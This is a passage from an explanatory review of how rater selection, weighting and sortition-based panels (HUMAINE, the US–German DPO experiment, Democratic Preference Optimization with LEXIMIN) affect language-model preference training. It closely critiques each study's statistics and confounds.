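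The simulation also made weighting easy. The two types of rater differed by a fixed amount, and the researchers knew exactly who belonged to which, so correcting the mix was almost bound to correct the average. The experiment shows that a model can learn from copied labels much as it learns from new ones, but not that age or ethnicity would capture the disagreements between real raters. And because RoBERTa only classified tweets, the experiment didn't test whether PAIR would change the opinions a chatbot expresses.

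### HUMAINE: weighting a leaderboard

HUMAINE applies weighting to real groups, but only to compare finished models. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK to judge 28 models. They defined 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic categories in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. They collected roughly equal numbers of comparisons from each group, between 1,848 and 2,636, rather than recruiting in proportion to the population. This gave small groups enough raters, and they then used weights to correct the proportions.

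Each rater chose a topic and discussed it with two unnamed models, sending every message to both. After at least three turns, the rater picked an overall winner or declared a tie, and did the same for four narrower qualities such as reasoning and communication style.

To turn these choices into rankings, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry formula to allow for ties and differences between groups. When a rater compares models $i$ and $j$, the advantage of $i$ is

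$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(u_i - u_j)$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's general appeal, and $u$ is the sum of three adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The factor $1/\sqrt{3}$ keeps the combined adjustments on the same scale as a single one. The probabilities of the three outcomes are

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \quad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{Z}, \quad P(j \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}, \quad Z = e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu$$

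A larger $\nu$ means more ties. The researchers estimated these numbers together with partial pooling, initially assuming that differences between groups are small. They then averaged each model's group adjustments, weighted by population shares, and added the result to $\theta$. The weights therefore apply to the estimated group effects, so no single comparison gets a large weight. Neither country's census records party support, so the political shares must come from another source, such as polls.

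Raters differed most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% estimated probability of being the best, and did better with older raters.

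Ranks exaggerate some of these differences, because many of the lower-ranked models had scores so close that a small change in score could move one of them several places. But chance probably does not explain why age stands out, since the groups were of similar size and chance should have affected political and ethnic groups too.

The small effect of politics is limited evidence about political disagreement, because raters mostly asked for information and the most common subjects were health, sports, technology and cooking. A Democrat and a Republican may well prefer the same model for sports questions but disagree sharply about its answers on abortion. HUMAINE shows that age affects which model people like, but it does not show whether people agree with a model's opinions.

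The method also assumes that group effects add up, so that being over 55 has the same effect on a Labour supporter as on a Conservative. Petrova and colleagues checked this using the rate of ties. In the US, combinations of attributes explained between 7% and 41% of the variation between groups, but never changed the rate by more than 2 percentage points. In the UK, the largest effect was 8.5 points, but some combinations had very little data, such as Black supporters of Reform UK, with only 26 observations. With all three attributes combined, nearly half the groups had fewer than 100 observations, so the researchers kept the simpler model.

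HUMAINE did not train any models, so it cannot show that weighting raters changes their outputs. It measures quality by rater preference, which can differ greatly from performance on technical tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, ranked only 13th on HELM, a collection of such tests.

The researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to raters and so has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of raters matters. In its *Product Updates*, the company presents HUMAINE as expertise it now uses to help customers train and evaluate AI. It has released the data and code, so other researchers can check the rankings.

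### When raters differ from the rest of their group

All weighting assumes that, among people with the same attributes, the decision to become a rater is unrelated to the preferences being measured. A weight of 2.5, for example, counts each rater from group B as 2.5 people with identical opinions.

Suppose 20% of group B prefers X, but 40% of the people from B who sign up for rating work do. The weighted estimate is then (70% + 40%)/2 = 55%, so X still wrongly comes out ahead. Weighting can also increase the error. If 70% of each group prefers X, but only 20% of the recruited raters from B do, the unweighted estimate is 60% and the weighted estimate is 45%. The effective sample size is 64 in every case, so checking it would not reveal the bias.

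People over 55 who do online tasks on Prolific are probably more comfortable with technology than most people their age. The real gap between younger and older people could therefore be larger than the gap HUMAINE measured, and giving the older raters more weight would not correct for this.

Eckman and colleagues recommend using social science research to identify the characteristics that affect both who becomes a rater and how people judge, then weighting on those. This helps only if raters report the characteristics accurately and good population figures exist. A developer can also check the weights by asking raters a few questions from a high-quality survey. If the weighted answers differ from the public's, the weights don't account for every relevant difference between the raters and the public, although a match on those questions doesn't guarantee a match on others.

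### Weights also multiply noise

Even a typical rater can misread an answer or click at random, and a large weight multiplies the mistake. PAIR would copy random answers along with careful ones. If four of the 20 raters in B answered at random and two of them chose X, the weighted estimate would rise from 45% to 48%. Four raters answering at random in A would move it by only half a percentage point.

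In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings used in RLHF do not express real preferences. Some raters in PRISM scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once, and one gave a chatbot's routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They also examined *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which US raters scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

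To test whether this affects group verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with random selections of that person's scores. They then simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority vote whether each prompt scored above 50. Using only the more consistent half of the raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters also scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average.

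These flips do not show that the consistent panels were right. The appendix counts 17 flipped prompts, and another 11 flips when the panels contained only the less consistent raters. Some prompts were probably so close to the threshold that any change of panel could flip them. The measure of consistency is also questionable, because one theme can include both mild and serious requests. A rater who distinguishes between them will give more varied scores, and so look less consistent, than one who calls them all dangerous. Filtering may therefore remove a more permissive opinion as well as noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

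Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer cannot screen for it by group, and demographic weights will not correct it. The developer can check for it more directly by showing raters some of the same items again. Repeating 5% of the items adds about 5% to the cost. But removing unreliable raters from a small group further increases the weight of those who remain. If the developer dropped four of the 20 raters in B, the weight of the remaining 16 would rise from 2.5 to 3, and the effective sample size would fall from 64 to 53.

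## Training on one group's ratings at a time: the US and German experiment

Quotas and weights are worth using only if a model trained on one group's ratings behaves differently from one trained on another's. PRISM and HUMAINE compared finished models, so they could not test this, and Eckman and colleagues used simulated groups. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on real people's ratings, one group at a time.

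The experiment had 1,095 participants recruited through Prolific, of whom 563 were in the US, 525 were in Germany and seven did not give a country. Each person read five prompts with one answer each and rated every answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Emotional awareness meant recognising and considering the user's feelings. This produced 5,475 ratings per dimension, or 27,375 in total.

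All 1,761 prompt-answer pairs related to gender. One prompt was a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". Wizard-Vicuna, a model without safety filtering, generated the answers under five conditions. The researchers gave it no extra instruction in one condition, and in the other four they told it to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person, or with a focus on equality. The answers could therefore differ in political views as well as politeness. About three people rated each pair on average, and their ratings differed for 85% of the pairs.

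### How the groups' ratings differed

Ali and colleagues estimated the effect of each attribute while holding the others constant and adjusting for how strict or lenient each person generally was. The percentages they report refer to odds. For example, they say men rated answers "18% less toxic" than women did, which means that if half of women would rate an answer above some level of toxicity, about 45% of comparable men would. The last column of the table converts the other effects in the same way.

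| Group | Compared with | Dimension | Odds ratio | Share rating higher, if 50% of the comparison group do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black people | White people | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
| Black people | White people | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |
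| Aged 51 to 60 | Aged 18 to 30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 37% |

These seven were the only significant effects among the 70 the researchers estimated, and all had p-values of about 0.01 or less. Chance alone would produce about one such effect, so most of the differences are probably real. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any dimension, and liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly on toxicity.

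But two groups can differ in their average ratings and still produce the same model. If conservatives rated every answer half a point higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, both groups would still put the answers in the same order. DPO uses only which of two answers is rated higher, so it would produce the same model from either group's ratings. The models can differ only if the training comparisons differ, and the regression did not estimate whether the groups ranked answers differently.

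### What the trained models did

Ali and colleagues compared training on women's and men's ratings of toxicity, liberals' and conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness, and White and Black people's ratings of emotional awareness. In each comparison, both groups supplied the same number of ratings. For DPO, they used the better-rated answer as the preferred one and the worse-rated answer as the rejected one. They repeated the training on "uncensored" versions of seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

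GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rated each of the trained models' answers for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as yes or no. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with its ratings 85% of the time on average.

To combine the seven models, the researchers calculated a weighted average of the differences:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i w_i \theta_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

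Here $\theta_i$ is the difference between the two groups' versions of model $i$, $\sigma_i^2$ is the random error in that difference, and $\tau^2$ is how much the true difference varies between models. Models with more precise results get more weight, but a large $\tau^2$ makes the weights nearly equal.

| Models compared | Outcome | Pooled difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's minus men's | Toxicity score | -0.035 | 0.002 |
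| Liberals' minus conservatives' | Share of answers judged emotionally aware | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White raters' minus Black raters' | Share of answers judged emotionally aware | +0.046 | 0.001 |

The paper's introduction gives these as 3.4, 5.0 and 4.7 percentage points, which differ slightly from the pooled figures. About five more answers per hundred counted as emotionally aware when the ratings came from liberals rather than conservatives.

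Black and conservative participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. One possible reason is that lenient ratings give a model less information about what to avoid. Another is that GPT-4o-mini's scoring of emotional awareness is closer to that of White and liberal raters. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the people who supplied the ratings did not judge the trained models. Black participants might well have found the model trained on Black people's ratings more emotionally aware, despite its lower score.

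Ali and colleagues also scored each model on the dimension it had not been trained for. The women's and men's toxicity models did not differ significantly in emotional awareness (p = 0.860), and the liberal and conservative models did not differ significantly in toxicity (p = 0.500). The comparison by ethnicity also showed no significant difference (p = 0.880). Ali and colleagues conclude that a group's preferences affect only the trained dimension.

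That conclusion is probably too strong. In a separate experiment on everyone's ratings, training for low toxicity raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as the 0.083 from training on emotional awareness. Training on emotional awareness alone also lowered toxicity by about 0.15. The two dimensions are therefore closely linked, and a group difference of 0.035 on one could easily produce a difference on the other too small to detect.

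Neither outcome measures a shift in opinion, because a model can become more polite without changing the positions it takes. The answers in the training data came from opposing viewpoints, so training on liberals' or conservatives' ratings could have led the models to take different positions on gender roles. The researchers did not test for this.

### Rater groups compared with design choices

The paper argues that technical choices matter even more than who the raters are. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote, and using a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than using a binary one. These are relative changes, so they look much larger than 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points. The next table shows the toxicity results on the same 0-to-1 scale.

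| Choice | Reduction in toxicity | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | - | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of binary | 0.242 against 0.198 | 0.044 |
| All ratings instead of majority vote | 0.242 against 0.158 | 0.084 |
| DPO instead of Group Relative Policy Optimization | 0.159 against 0.020 | 0.139 |

Group Relative Policy Optimization is a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt and favours those that score above their average. The last row comes from training on toxicity and emotional awareness together, so its reductions are not directly comparable with those in the rows above.

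On this scale, choosing between men's and women's ratings matters almost as much as choosing between a binary and a five-point scale. Both effects are small compared with the 0.242 reduction from training on the full set of toxicity ratings. By contrast, the 0.049 gap in emotional awareness between the models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings is more than half the 0.083 gain from training on everyone's ratings.

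The 53% figure needs a closer look, because Ali and colleagues take it as evidence that disagreement between raters contains useful information. They compared five ways of handling it:

| Method | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use only the first rater | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves only one label per answer and no record of disagreement. Majority voting did little better than using one rater. This makes sense with about three raters and five possible ratings, because often no rating has a majority. If three people choose "strongly disagree", "neutral" and "agree", the vote is tied, and the researchers' procedure picks one of the three at random. The average takes all three ratings into account and comes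 out as "neutral". With 50 raters per answer, a majority vote would be much less erratic, and its disadvantage might shrink.

Unanimous ratings gave the worst results, but only about 15% of the pairs had them (roughly 260 of 1,761), so a lack of data could explain much of the result. The binary scale also had less data, because the researchers made it by merging the five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones. Nobody rated answers on a binary scale, and people might have judged differently if they had to choose between yes and no.

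GPT-4o-mini applied the same definition of toxicity to every answer, regardless of which raters had disagreed about it. So even if keeping every rating does lower toxicity, that would not show that the model represents minorities better.

### Disagreement within groups

If each group's members mostly agreed with each other, training on the group would give the model a clear set of preferences. They did not. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha:

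$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement among people who rated the same item and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the ratings were assigned at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Alpha was 0.38 for both women and men, 0.39 for liberals, 0.33 for conservatives, 0.35 for White people and 0.44 for Black people. Two women who rated the same answer therefore disagreed about 62% as much as they would have by chance.

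Other work also suggests that group membership is a weak predictor of how a particular person will judge a text. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models on five datasets to predict individuals' ratings and found that demographic attributes alone were not enough. The models learned mainly from examples of how each person had rated other texts. A group can still have a distinct average, which is all a group-trained model needs, but the average will hide most of the variation among its members.

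Low agreement also makes the average harder to estimate. Each participant received five random pairs, so the study's 138 Black participants could supply at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and at least 1,071 of the 1,761 pairs had no Black rater. Many of the answers in the Black training set must also have differed from those in the White training set. This does not favour either group systematically, but it adds another source of chance differences between the models.

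The p-values do not fully account for this. They come from seven models, so the result is unlikely to depend on one model's quirks. But all seven learned from the same participants, so their agreement does not show that a new sample of men and women would give the same result. If an unusually strict group of women happened to see some unusually offensive answers, that coincidence could affect all seven models.

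Splitting the women at random into two groups and training a model on each would show how much the results differ when gender does not. If two random groups of women often produced a toxicity gap of 0.035, the gap between women and men would be weak evidence that gender affected the results. The experiment did not include this control.

The characteristic used to group the raters may also not be what caused the difference. The researchers controlled for age, politics, ethnicity and country when they analyzed the ratings, but for training they balanced the groups only by number of ratings. If the liberals were younger than the conservatives, for instance, age could explain part of the political difference. This matters more to a developer who plans to weight raters by politics and expects that to correct the model than to one who only wants to know what happens when liberals supply the ratings.

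### Whether training affected capability

Ali and colleagues tested general knowledge using 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers subjects such as mathematics, science and history. Models trained on one group's ratings scored between 2.9 points below and 4.5 points above the models they started from. The largest drop and the largest gain both came from training on White people's ratings, in two different models.

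No group had a consistent advantage. Averaged over the seven models, the women's and men's versions differed by about 0.8 points, and the other two pairs by about 0.2 points or less. With 1,000 questions, the random error on a single score near 50% is about 1.6 points, so most of the individual changes could be due to chance. Two of the models started at about 24% and 25%, roughly what guessing would give on a four-option test, so their scores had little room to fall.

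These results make a large, general loss of knowledge unlikely in the stronger models, but they do not show that the answers stayed useful. A model can become less toxic by giving vague answers or declining to engage with the question, and this might not show up in its MMLU score. Participants rated the helpfulness of the original answers, but the researchers scored the trained models only for toxicity and emotional awareness. They also say that MMLU does not measure what the training was meant to change.

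### Neutral feedback from four countries

A much smaller experiment did measure opinions. *do llms learn hidden preferences from neutral feedback*, a post two researchers submitted to the online forum LessWrong, describes their study at Stanford. The study tested whether a model could pick up a country's political and social opinions from that country's raters' preferences in everyday conversations.

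The researchers took ratings from PRISM, leaving out conversations about values and controversial subjects. They used DPO to train four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. Each copy learned from about 600 comparisons by raters in a different country (the US, the UK, Chile or Mexico). The researchers then gave the models questions from GlobalOpinionQA and compared the probability each model assigned to an answer with the share of people in each of the four countries who chose it.

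None of the four models reliably matched its own country best relative to the others, as each should have if the raters' opinions had passed to the models. All four were closer to American and British opinion, with a similarity of about 0.74, than to Chilean and Mexican opinion, at about 0.70 to 0.72. The UK model matched American opinion slightly better than the US model did. The opinions already present in Qwen, or its weaknesses in answering surveys, seem to have mattered more than which country's ratings it was trained on.

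The researchers also compared the models' writing style by measuring 22 features of their responses to 30 neutral prompts. The US model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, while the UK model used more question marks. These were the only features whose 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. About one of the 22 would do so by chance, so three is weak evidence of a difference. The post also gives an overall divergence of 0.1474 between the US and UK models' writing, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how much two samples from the same model would differ.

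A classifier using these features to distinguish the two models was right 52.67% of the time, with a spread of 9.57 points across test runs. This result is better described as indistinguishable from random guessing, although the post calls it just above random. The models' internal activations were nearly identical until the last layers, which is consistent with small changes to punctuation and formatting.

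This study is informal and deserves less weight than the experiment by Ali and colleagues. It has not been peer reviewed. LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written largely by a language model, which is not a judgement on the experiment. The researchers call the study "purely preliminary and exploratory" and acknowledge that a larger model or more data might give a different result.

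The training signal may also have been weaker than they intended. To make sure preferences were strong, they required the preferred answer to score at least 2 points higher than the rejected one. That is a very small gap on PRISM's 100-point slider, especially given the inconsistent scoring that Ghafouri and colleagues found.

More importantly, rating neutral conversations is an indirect way to change a model's opinions. The null result suggests that a US rater's choice between two travel itineraries does not noticeably affect what the model says about religion. The experiment did not test the effect of choosing between two answers about religion. Ali and colleagues trained on contested material but did not measure opinions. A direct test would train models on different groups' ratings of contested answers, then ask those models survey questions and check the quality of their other answers.

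Suitable data are scarce. *BA-DPO* (2026), which studies biases that raters share, found no public preference dataset that both identifies its raters and contains answers with markers of gender or race, so it used one dataset with artificial biases. PRISM does record detailed information about its raters, so *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) could use it to train models on ratings from panels of raters.

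## Training on a panel drawn by lot: Democratic Preference Optimization

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells treat PRISM's raters like volunteers for a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people who meet to study a political question and recommend an answer. Organisers choose the members partly by lot, a practice called sortition. In Ireland, two such assemblies led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion.

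Democratic Preference Optimization has two versions. Hard Panel draws one panel of raters to match the US population and trains a model only on that panel's preferences. Soft Panel trains on everyone's preferences but weights each rater by their chance of being drawn for the panel.

### Drawing a fair panel

Assembly organisers invite thousands of people at random. Typically only 2 to 5% accept, and some groups, such as university graduates, accept more often than others. The organisers then draw a panel from these volunteers, subject to quotas. For example, a panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.

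Many supporters of sortition also want every volunteer to have the same chance of serving, but quotas usually make this impossible. Suppose an organiser draws 20 people from the pool of 100 raters, ten from each group. Each of the 80 people in group A has a 10/80 = 12.5% chance, and each of the 20 people in group B has a 10/20 = 50% chance. Statisticians call these chances inclusion probabilities.

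With several quotas, the method of drawing also affects people's chances. For example, a panel of two might need one man and one woman, and also one younger and one older person. Suppose the nine volunteers are six younger men, a younger woman, an older man and an older woman. To meet the quotas, the panel must pair either a younger man with the older woman or the younger woman with the older man.

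| Volunteer | Chance if an older person is drawn first | Chance under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|
| Each younger man | 8% | 14% |
| Younger woman | 50% | 14% |
| Older man | 50% | 14% |
| Older woman | 50% | 86% |

An organiser might first toss a coin between the two older people, because they are scarce. Each younger man then has a 1 in 12 chance of being picked. LEXIMIN, the algorithm in the last column, picks the pair of the younger woman and the older man one time in seven, so nobody's chance is below 1 in 7. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, designed LEXIMIN to make the lowest chance in the pool as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on.

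They compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, an algorithm the Sortition Foundation in the UK had used before. LEGACY adds people one at a time and uses a rule of thumb to avoid breaking a quota later. The table gives the results for four of the ten real assemblies they tested.

| Organiser | Volunteers | Panel size | Average chance | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
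| Sortition Foundation (largest pool) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% or less | 2.6% |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | 0.03% or less | 2.4% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% or less | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% or less | 20.0% |

The volunteers with the lowest chances under LEGACY tended to have many characteristics that were over-represented in the pool, like the younger men in the example.

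A large pool contains far too many possible panels to list, so LEXIMIN builds its lottery gradually:

1. It starts with a few panels that meet the quotas.
2. It finds the fairest lottery over those panels.
3. It searches for another panel that would improve the lottery the most, and adds it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no further panel would help, then draws one panel from the final lottery.

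This took between one second and 67 minutes on the ten datasets.

### Hard Panel and Soft Panel

Let $\ell$ be the DPO loss on one comparison and $N_i$ the number of comparisons that rater $i$ supplied. The rater's average loss is

$$L_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{rater } i} \ell_j(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Because this is an average, a rater with 80 comparisons counts no more than one with 20. Hard Panel draws a panel $S$ of $k$ raters and minimises

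$$\text{Hard}_S(\theta) = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} L_i(\theta)}{k}$$

Soft Panel uses all the raters, each weighted by their inclusion probability $\pi_i$:

$$\text{Soft}(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i L_i(\theta)}{\sum_i \pi_i}$$

For any given model, Soft Panel's loss equals the average of Hard Panel's loss over all the panels that the lottery might draw. The proof is short. Rater $i$ contributes $L_i/k$ to Hard Panel's loss when drawn and nothing otherwise. This happens with probability $\pi_i$, so the expected loss is

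$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[\text{Hard}_S(\theta)\big] = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i L_i(\theta)}{k}$$

The inclusion probabilities sum to the expected panel size. Every panel has exactly $k$ members, so $\sum_i \pi_i = k$, and the two expressions are equal.

In the 100-rater example, the chances of 12.5% and 50% give each person in group B four times the weight of a person in group A. The post-stratification weights of 0.625 and 2.5 have the same ratio, so with a single attribute Soft Panel is ordinary post-stratification. With several attributes, it resembles raking. Every panel in the lottery meets the quotas, so the weighted pool meets them too.

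Despite the proof, the two versions can produce different models, because Hard Panel trains on one draw, which can differ from the average. In the example, 45% of the population prefers X, but about 18% of the possible panels of 20 contain a majority for X. A model trained on one of those panels would wrongly learn to favour X.

Soft Panel avoids this risk, and it never has a smaller effective sample size than a single panel. No probability exceeds 1, so $\pi_i^2 \le \pi_i$, and Kish's formula gives

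$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k^2}{\sum_i \pi_i^2} \ge \frac{k^2}{\sum_i \pi_i} = k$$

For the 100 raters, Soft Panel has an effective sample size of 64 against 20 for one panel.

An assembly needs a smaller panel because 1,727 people cannot hold a discussion in one room. Model training can use ratings from all of them, and PRISM's raters scored answers alone, so there was no discussion for a smaller group to improve. A developer could save money by drawing the panel before paying people to rate answers, but Sana, Wu and Wells drew theirs after everyone's ratings had been collected.

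### The experiment

The researchers converted PRISM's conversations into 57,750 preference pairs from 1,394 raters. They set quotas on seven attributes to match the US population, using survey estimates for attributes the census does not cover, such as religion. LEXIMIN then drew a panel of 145 people. The panel met all the quotas, and no group's share was more than 4.4 percentage points from its target.

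The researchers started with three Llama base models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, none of them trained for conversation. They used DPO to train four versions of each: one on the full pool without weights, one with Soft Panel, one with Hard Panel, and one on the 230 people in PRISM's census-matched US sample. Every version received 3,538 training updates, so training went through the smaller datasets more times.

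Sana, Wu and Wells tested whether the models had moved closer to the values of the US public. They needed a statement of those values that did not come from PRISM, so they used a list of 75 rules for chatbots that a separate group of Americans had helped to write.

### The public constitution

The list comes from a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region, but not race, which the company did not track (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) says the aim was a "roughly representative sample". The researchers also excluded people who had not read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot studies without this filter had produced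 too many nonsense answers.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. Moderators removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275.

Polis then sorted participants by their voting patterns into two opinion groups. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies the share of each group that agreed:

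$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cutoff of about 0.723. The researchers chose this cutoff to get 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. After merging similar statements, they had 75 clauses, each an instruction for how a model should choose between two responses.

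A statement needed the support of at least 72% of each group to pass, a stricter cutoff than a simple majority, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The cutoff could protect a group from rules it disliked, but it also excluded any rule that divided one group, however much that rule mattered to the other.

### Which models followed the constitution best

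For each clause, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions. The five versions of each Llama model, including the untrained one, answered all 3,000 questions. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers to each question by how well they followed the clause. It did this five times per question, with the answers in a new random order each time, for a total of 15,000 rankings per model size.

Among the 8-billion-parameter models, Soft Panel beat the model trained on the full pool 52.0% of the time, and Hard Panel beat it 61.8% of the time. Hard Panel also beat the model trained on the US sample 57.6% of the time. The next table shows each model's Borda score, which is the number of the other four models it beat in a ranking, on average.

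| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Approximate passes through the data | Average number of models beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None | - | - | - | 1.49 |

The order was the same for all three sizes and all six methods of combining the rankings. But the methods all used the same judgements, so their agreement adds little evidence. The judge, GPT-5.2, showed only a slight preference for longer answers, which won 53.7% of comparisons, and its five repeated rankings were similar. However, repeating the rankings with the same judge cannot reveal a bias that affects all of them.

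Sana, Wu and Wells conclude that representative panels improve training, and that the advantage grows with model size. Soft Panel's lead over the full pool grew from 0.038 to 0.045 to 0.076, but Hard Panel's lead did not grow steadily, going from 0.49 to 0.56 to 0.53. The largest model also came from a different Llama release, so it differed from the others in more than size.

### Whether representativeness explains the gain

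Soft Panel improved much less than Hard Panel, although it corrects the demographic mix in the same way and has at least as large an effective sample size. At 8 billion parameters, it gained 0.076 over the full pool, about 14% of Hard Panel's gain of 0.529. For the smaller models, it achieved about 8% of Hard Panel's gain. If matching the US population caused the improvement, the two panels should have done about equally well.

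Even the small gain from Soft Panel could come from removing the extra influence of raters who made many comparisons, rather than from the lottery weights. The unweighted baseline counts every comparison equally, which gives those raters more influence. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have trained a model that averaged each rater's comparisons and then weighted all raters equally, but they did not report one.

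Most of Hard Panel's advantage must come from something that Soft Panel lacks, possibly repetition. Hard Panel had a tenth of the data but the same number of updates, so it trained on each pair about 20 times, compared with twice for the full pool. This explanation is consistent with the results, in which both models trained on small datasets beat both models trained on all the raters.

The researchers partly checked this. Training had changed the parameters of the Hard Panel and US sample models more than those of the other two, so they retrained the first two with fewer updates to make the total change about the same for all four.

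| Model | Updates | Approximate passes | Relative change in parameters | Average number of models beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel, original | 3,538 | 20 | 0.275% | 2.46 |
| Hard Panel, matched | 2,200 | 12 | 0.242% | 2.44 |
| US sample, original | 3,538 | 12 | 0.291% | 2.12 |
| US sample, matched | 2,100 | 7 | 0.236% | 2.12 |
| Full pool | 3,538 | 2 | 0.240% | 1.93 to 1.94 |

The scores barely moved, so Hard Panel did not win simply because its parameters had changed more. The check also gives some evidence that repetition does not explain Hard Panel's lead over the US sample. The matched Hard Panel model and the original US sample model each made about 12 passes, and Hard Panel still scored about 0.3 higher.

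Repetition could still explain much of the lead over the full pool. Both retrained models went through their data at least seven times, and most of the benefit of repetition may come before the seventh pass. Training a model on a panel of 145 random raters, with no quotas and the same number of updates, would settle whether the quotas caused the lead. If that model did as well as Hard Panel, they did not.

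Hard Panel's lead over the US sample is harder to attribute to representativeness because the quotas set US proportions for attributes such as religion but did not require members to live in the US. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in PRISM's US study, while 27 were in the UK study and 62 came from elsewhere. A panel mostly from outside the US therefore beat a sample drawn entirely from the US study on a test of values chosen by Americans.

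The panel matched more attributes than the US sample, which Kirk and colleagues had balanced only on age, ethnicity and gender. Matching more attributes may have helped, but Hard Panel also gave each rater equal weight, and the paper describes no such adjustment for the US sample. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences.

Sana, Wu and Wells suggest that LEXIMIN itself helped, because it gives people with rare combinations of characteristics a reasonable chance of selection. Evidence from real assemblies does not support this well. Flanigan and colleagues found that the people LEGACY almost never picked had common characteristics, not rare ones. In the one assembly where they examined combinations such as young women, LEGACY and LEXIMIN represented them about equally well. Fair chances of selection also stop mattering once the panel is drawn, because the other 1,249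 raters then have no influence on a Hard Panel model.

The researchers trained on only one panel, and that draw may have been lucky. PRISM's raters wrote their own prompts, so a different panel would have supplied different topics as well as different opinions. The 95% confidence interval for Hard Panel's win rate against the full pool, 60.2 to 63.4%, accounts for the choice of test questions but not the choice of panel. Training on ten panels from the same lottery would show how much the result depends on who was drawn.

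### Following the public's rules and sharing its opinions

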